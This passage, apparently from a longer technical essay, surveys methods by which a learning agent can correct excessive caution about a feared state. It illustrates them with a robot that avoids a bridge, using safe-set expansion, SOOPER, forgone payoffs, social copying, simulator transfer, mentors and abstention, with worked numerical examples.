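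The second bridge sways by 11 cm at 6.5 km/h but by only 4 cm at 10 km/h. The robot could reach 10 km/h before driving onto the bridge, so it would never have to cross at the dangerous speed. But from its readings up to 6 km/h, the robot can infer only that the sway at 10 km/h is between 2 and 18 cm. The phantom danger therefore persists, however often the robot repeats the permitted crossings.

*BOATS* (2024) shows the same failure with SafeOpt, a related algorithm that searches for the best setting of a system. The safe settings ran from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15, and the best one was 14. SafeOpt started in the lower range and never reached 14. Turchetta and colleagues note that surrounding unsafe states limit what any algorithm can certify as safe without entering one of them.

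The result also depends on L. If the engineers set it to 1 cm per km/h, then after its first slow crossing of the second bridge, the robot would treat every speed up to 9 km/h as safe, including the dangerous ones. If they set it to 4 cm per km/h, the robot would need about six crossings of the first bridge instead of three.

Some newer methods use smoothness differently. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) uses a known L to enlarge the safe set and samples only near the set's boundary, but still finds the whole reachable safe region up to a tolerance. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) drops the distance rule and accepts a state if the Gaussian process's pessimistic prediction of danger is below the limit. The designer must then choose how far each measurement influences its neighbours, which serves much the same purpose as choosing L.

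### SOOPER

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a whole policy that is safe but too cautious. Their agent, SOOPER, gets this policy from a simulator or from old data and uses it as a fallback while it learns a better one. It also learns a model of its environment, in practice a group of neural networks whose disagreement measures the uncertainty. Each round of training has two parts:

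1. On the real system, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the next action and then following the fallback. If the total is below the limit, it takes the action. Otherwise the fallback takes over.
2. In its learned model, the agent plans without a cost limit, but a simulated trip ends wherever the fallback would take over. The agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the fallback would earn from there. It also gets a bonus for going where the networks disagree.

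The agent therefore looks for trips that do better than the fallback and gathers data where its model is uncertain. Unlike ORAC, it raises its cost estimate where its predictions differ from one another.

Suppose the fallback is to reverse off the bridge and take the corridor, and the limit is a 5% risk of collapse. A few metres onto the bridge, the networks predict a 1% risk for driving one metre further and then reversing, and their disagreement adds 6 percentage points. The total of 7% is over the limit, so the robot turns back. If data from the first few metres reduce the amount added for disagreement to 2 points, the total is 3%, and the robot drives on.

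Wendl and colleagues prove that the agent stays within the cost limit in every episode with high probability, and that its average loss of reward per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes, among other things, known limits on how fast dynamics, rewards and costs change, and a model whose uncertainty margins contain the true values. It also assumes that the fallback is at least as safe as the best policy from every state, so a robot halfway across the bridge must be able to reverse at no more risk than driving on.

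SOOPER's theory treats the cost of each state and action as given, while its practical version also learns the cost from data. Like ORAC, SOOPER can therefore correct caution that comes from an uncertain model, but it has no special protection against a false record in those data.

In simulation, the researchers trained the cautious policies under altered dynamics and then continued training under the true ones. SOOPER stayed within the limit in all five tasks, and it did at least about as well as each competing method in the tasks where that method did too. It also stayed within the limit when it started from a policy trained on 2 million logged steps, and when swinging up a pole using only small greyscale images.

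The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tires. The fallback came from a simulator. Over five training runs, the car ended with roughly twice the fallback's reward and stayed within the safety limit throughout. This is good evidence that training on hardware can remove excess caution without causing accidents. However, the tires were real obstacles and the test included no false alarms, so it does not show how SOOPER would handle one.

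### Seeing what a crossing would have paid

The hot stove effect arises because learners see only the results of their own choices. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* predicts that people will take more risks if they also learn their forgone payoffs, the results they would have got from the options they rejected, and experiments support this. In Denrell's later formula, learning forgone payoffs makes h and l equal, because the learner gets as many results after a bad start as after a good one, and the bias disappears.

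Suppose the robot stays in the corridor but receives an accurate report each day of the reward it would have received for crossing the bridge. A robot that compares averages would return to the bridge after 11 good reports. The CVaR robot would need 391, or about a year and a half of working days, compared with 31 years under random exploration. If the bridge really collapsed one time in ten, the reports would include the collapses, and both robots would rightly stay away.

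Someone or something has to cross the bridge to produce these reports. The reports also have to apply to the robot, and a cyclist's safe crossing is weak evidence that the bridge can carry a heavy machine.

An agent may see what others choose without seeing what they earn. Toyokawa, Gaissmaier and Liljeholm (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, studied this case in simulations and in online experiments with 585 people. In the basic simulation, a safe option always paid 1 and a risky one paid 1.5 on average. Each learner chose an option with probability

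(1 − σ) × own tendency + σ × social influence

where σ is the weight on copying. The social influence of an option depends on how many others chose it:

N^θ / (sum of N^θ over all options)

Here N is the number of group members who chose the option, and a higher θ makes the learner follow the majority more strongly.

Suppose a robot would cross on 5% of trips on its own, and three of ten robots crossed the day before. With σ = 0.25 and θ = 1, its chance of crossing rises to about 11%. With θ = 4, the three robots that crossed have little influence compared with the seven that didn't, and its chance falls slightly, to 4.6%.

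In the simulations, moderate copying helped many groups of risk-averse learners return to the risky option when it was the better one. A few members still took the risk, and others copied them and then learned from their own payoffs. When the risky option was worse, copying did not produce a comparable shift towards it. The experiments with people followed the predicted pattern.

Copying is an indirect form of exploration. It makes the robot more likely to go back and find out whether the bridge is safe, although the other robots' choices do not show that it is. Very strong conformity can prevent the robot from finding out, and Toyokawa and colleagues cite earlier models in which such conformity left groups with shared false beliefs.

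### Logs and simulators

Existing data from a related task can also replace a visit to the feared state. In *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024) show theoretically why safe-set expansion on a single task can't cross a gap to reach a safe region disconnected from the starting data. To reach such regions, they add data from a related task, such as a simulation, where safety limits need not apply. One Gaussian process models both tasks and estimates how closely they correspond.

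This could allow the robot to cross the second bridge. Suppose its model predicts a sway of 6 cm at 10 km/h with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the robot accepts a speed only if the upper figure, the prediction plus two standard deviations, is at most 10 cm. The upper figure is 16 cm, so the robot rejects 10 km/h. A simulator for which the model made the same prediction then shows a sway of 4 cm. If the correlation between simulator and bridge is 0.9, the robot's prediction for the bridge becomes 4.2 cm with a standard deviation of about 2.2 cm. The upper figure falls to 8.6 cm, and the robot can cross. With a correlation of 0.5, the upper figure is 13.7 cm, which is still too high.

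In experiments, Li and colleagues found that such transfer reduced the data needed and let the learner explore several separate safe regions. But the robot can compare the simulator with the real bridge only at speeds it has tried. It has to assume that the two also match on the other side of the gap, where it relies on the simulator.

They also mention ways to deal with gaps without a related task. One allows for narrow gaps in which safety falls only slightly below the threshold. Another applies when a system approaches danger slowly enough for someone to stop it in time.

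Shared data can't correct the belief if they come from agents with the same fear. A hundred robots that all avoid the bridge make 25,000 trips a year through the corridor and add no crossings to the common log. Copying makes each robot even less likely to cross, because the others aren't crossing. With σ = 0.25, it lowers a robot's chance of crossing from 5% to 3.75%.

Duplicated records are even more harmful. Suppose each of the hundred robots inherits the original log, and a program pools the copies as if they were separate observations. The pooled log then contains 100 collapses in 1,000 crossings. Under the 15% rule that Löhr and colleagues use, the plausible range for the risk of collapse narrows from 0.6–37% to about 8–12%, though all the evidence still comes from one faulty reading. A simulator fitted to this log would also produce a collapse on one crossing in ten.

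### Asking a mentor

In many applications, a human mentor could tell the agent what to do in unfamiliar situations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) presents an algorithm that keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have matched the mentor's past answers. Before taking an action, it also asks for help if the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose that action. The algorithm assumes local generalisation, meaning that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one.

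Even with this assumption, an agent that asks the mentor less and less often can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the mentor's behaviour is too complicated to learn. If the mentor's policy belongs to a learnable class, however, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and how often it asks both fall towards zero as the time horizon grows.

The 2025 paper extends the method to agents that must also earn reward in environments where some mistakes are permanent. When a single number describes each situation, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls at least as fast as T^(−1/4), where T is the number of steps. Halving this share therefore takes up to 16 times as many steps.

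This agent learns nothing from its own rewards, so it can get a phantom danger only from its mentor, not from a faulty sensor. Regret in both papers is the difference between the mentor's performance and the agent's. If the mentor crosses the bridge, an agent that kept to the corridor would have a regret of 5 per trip, which the guarantee rules out in the long run. If the mentor wrongly fears the bridge, an agent that also avoids it has no regret, although it loses 1,250 a year.

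Plaut and colleagues contrast this with a 2019 algorithm by Kosoy, which can learn to do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. An occasional crossing by the mentor would then be enough. Kosoy's result applies only to a finite number of states and possible environments.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) combines a mentor with a deliberate fear of anything new. The agent is an idealised Bayesian learner like AIXI. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a very large loss, −L, possible. As long as rewards stay high, it has little to gain from a new scheme and much to lose.

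The mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. If the agent gives probability q to receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most

1 − q(L + 1)

With L = 99, a suspicion of 2% is therefore enough for the agent to hand over control. The agent also follows a randomly chosen mentor for occasional periods. A period starts at step t with probability t^(−1/3), which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000.

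Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent comes to do about as well as its best mentor at nearly every step. If L is large enough, it is also never the first to cause any event that a short program can recognise. They acknowledge that the agent doesn't distinguish good new events from bad ones, so some harmless actions remain unavailable to it. The agent can learn to cross the bridge if a mentor crosses and it sees the result, but it may never cross if no mentor does. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) had reached a similar result for one mentor, which they summed up as "pessimists respect precedent".

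A person can also help after the agent has made a mistake. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots to notice when they were stuck in a state they couldn't leave and to call a person. The person resets the environment and labels visited states as reversible or irreversible. Once a robot is stuck, all later states count as irreversible, so a binary search can find where it got stuck with about ten labels for a run of 1,000 states, instead of 1,000. On difficult object-handling tasks, the robots needed only around 100 interventions in 3 million steps.

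The labels cover only states the robot has visited, so they provide no evidence about a state it already avoids. The shortcut could even create phantom dangers, because if the person wrongly called the middle state of a run irreversible, the method would also mark the whole second half as irreversible.

### Abstaining

A mentor may not be available. In the 2025 bandit algorithm that Plaut developed with Sarah Liaw, the agent can instead abstain, for a certain reward of 0. Otherwise it commits to an existing policy that works in familiar situations but could do unlimited harm elsewhere. The algorithm follows three rules:

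- If a situation lies further than ln T from the familiar centre, where T is the planned number of rounds, the agent always abstains.
- Within that radius, the agent divides situations into small bins and commits by default.
- Once the results in a bin show with enough confidence that committing there does harm, the agent abstains in that bin permanently.

The agent runs tests only within the radius, where it tests a danger that it suspects only for lack of data. But a false record extreme enough to make the agent avoid a bin would do so permanently, because an agent that abstains doesn't learn what reward it would have received by committing.

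The agent's average loss per round still shrinks towards zero if situations keep coming from one fixed distribution, because distant situations are rare and the agent does not have to correct its view of them. Suppose the chance of a situation further away than r is e^(−r). With 1,000 rounds, the radius is about 6.9, and the agent can expect only one situation outside it, where abstaining gives up a reward of at most 1.

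The robot does not benefit from this, because it faces the same bridge every morning. If the bridge lies at a distance of 8, an agent that plans for 1,000 rounds never crosses it, while one that plans for 3,000 does, since ln 3,000 is just above 8. A longer planning horizon can therefore lead the agent to test the bridge without any new evidence about it. Liaw and Plaut suggest extending the trusted region around bins that have proved good, which would bring the method closer to safe-set expansion.

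### Whether the evidence would reveal a rotten bridge

A method can distinguish a phantom danger from a real one only if replacing the sound bridge with a rotten one would change the evidence the method uses.

| Method | Would the evidence change? | What the method takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-set expansion | Yes, if the weakness shows at speeds already cleared | Danger changes gradually, at a known maximum rate |
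| SOOPER | Yes, if the weakness shows before the fallback takes over | The model's uncertainty is accurate and the fallback is safe |
| Forgone payoffs | Yes | The reports are accurate and apply to the robot |
| Other agents' choices | Only if those agents notice the weakness | Some agents still cross |
| Old logs or a simulator | No, unless somebody updates them | The related task resembles the real one |
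| A mentor | Only if the mentor knows about the weakness | The mentor's judgement is sound |
| Abstention in distant situations | No | Such situations are rare |

Forgone payoffs provide the most direct evidence, but only because someone else enters the feared state. Safe-set expansion and SOOPER also use real measurements, but their assumptions determine how much those measurements can show about unvisited states. The assumption of smoothness is easiest to justify when engineers understand the physics, as they often do with loads and speeds, and harder to justify when a small change can have a sudden effect.

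A simulator or mentor gives the robot a judgement that someone has already made about the bridge. If that judgement is right, it can correct the robot's false alarm faster than any measurement. But a robot that relies on the judgement has no independent way to discover that it is wrong. A robot that relies on the assumption that the two routes' average rewards sum to 15 has the same problem.
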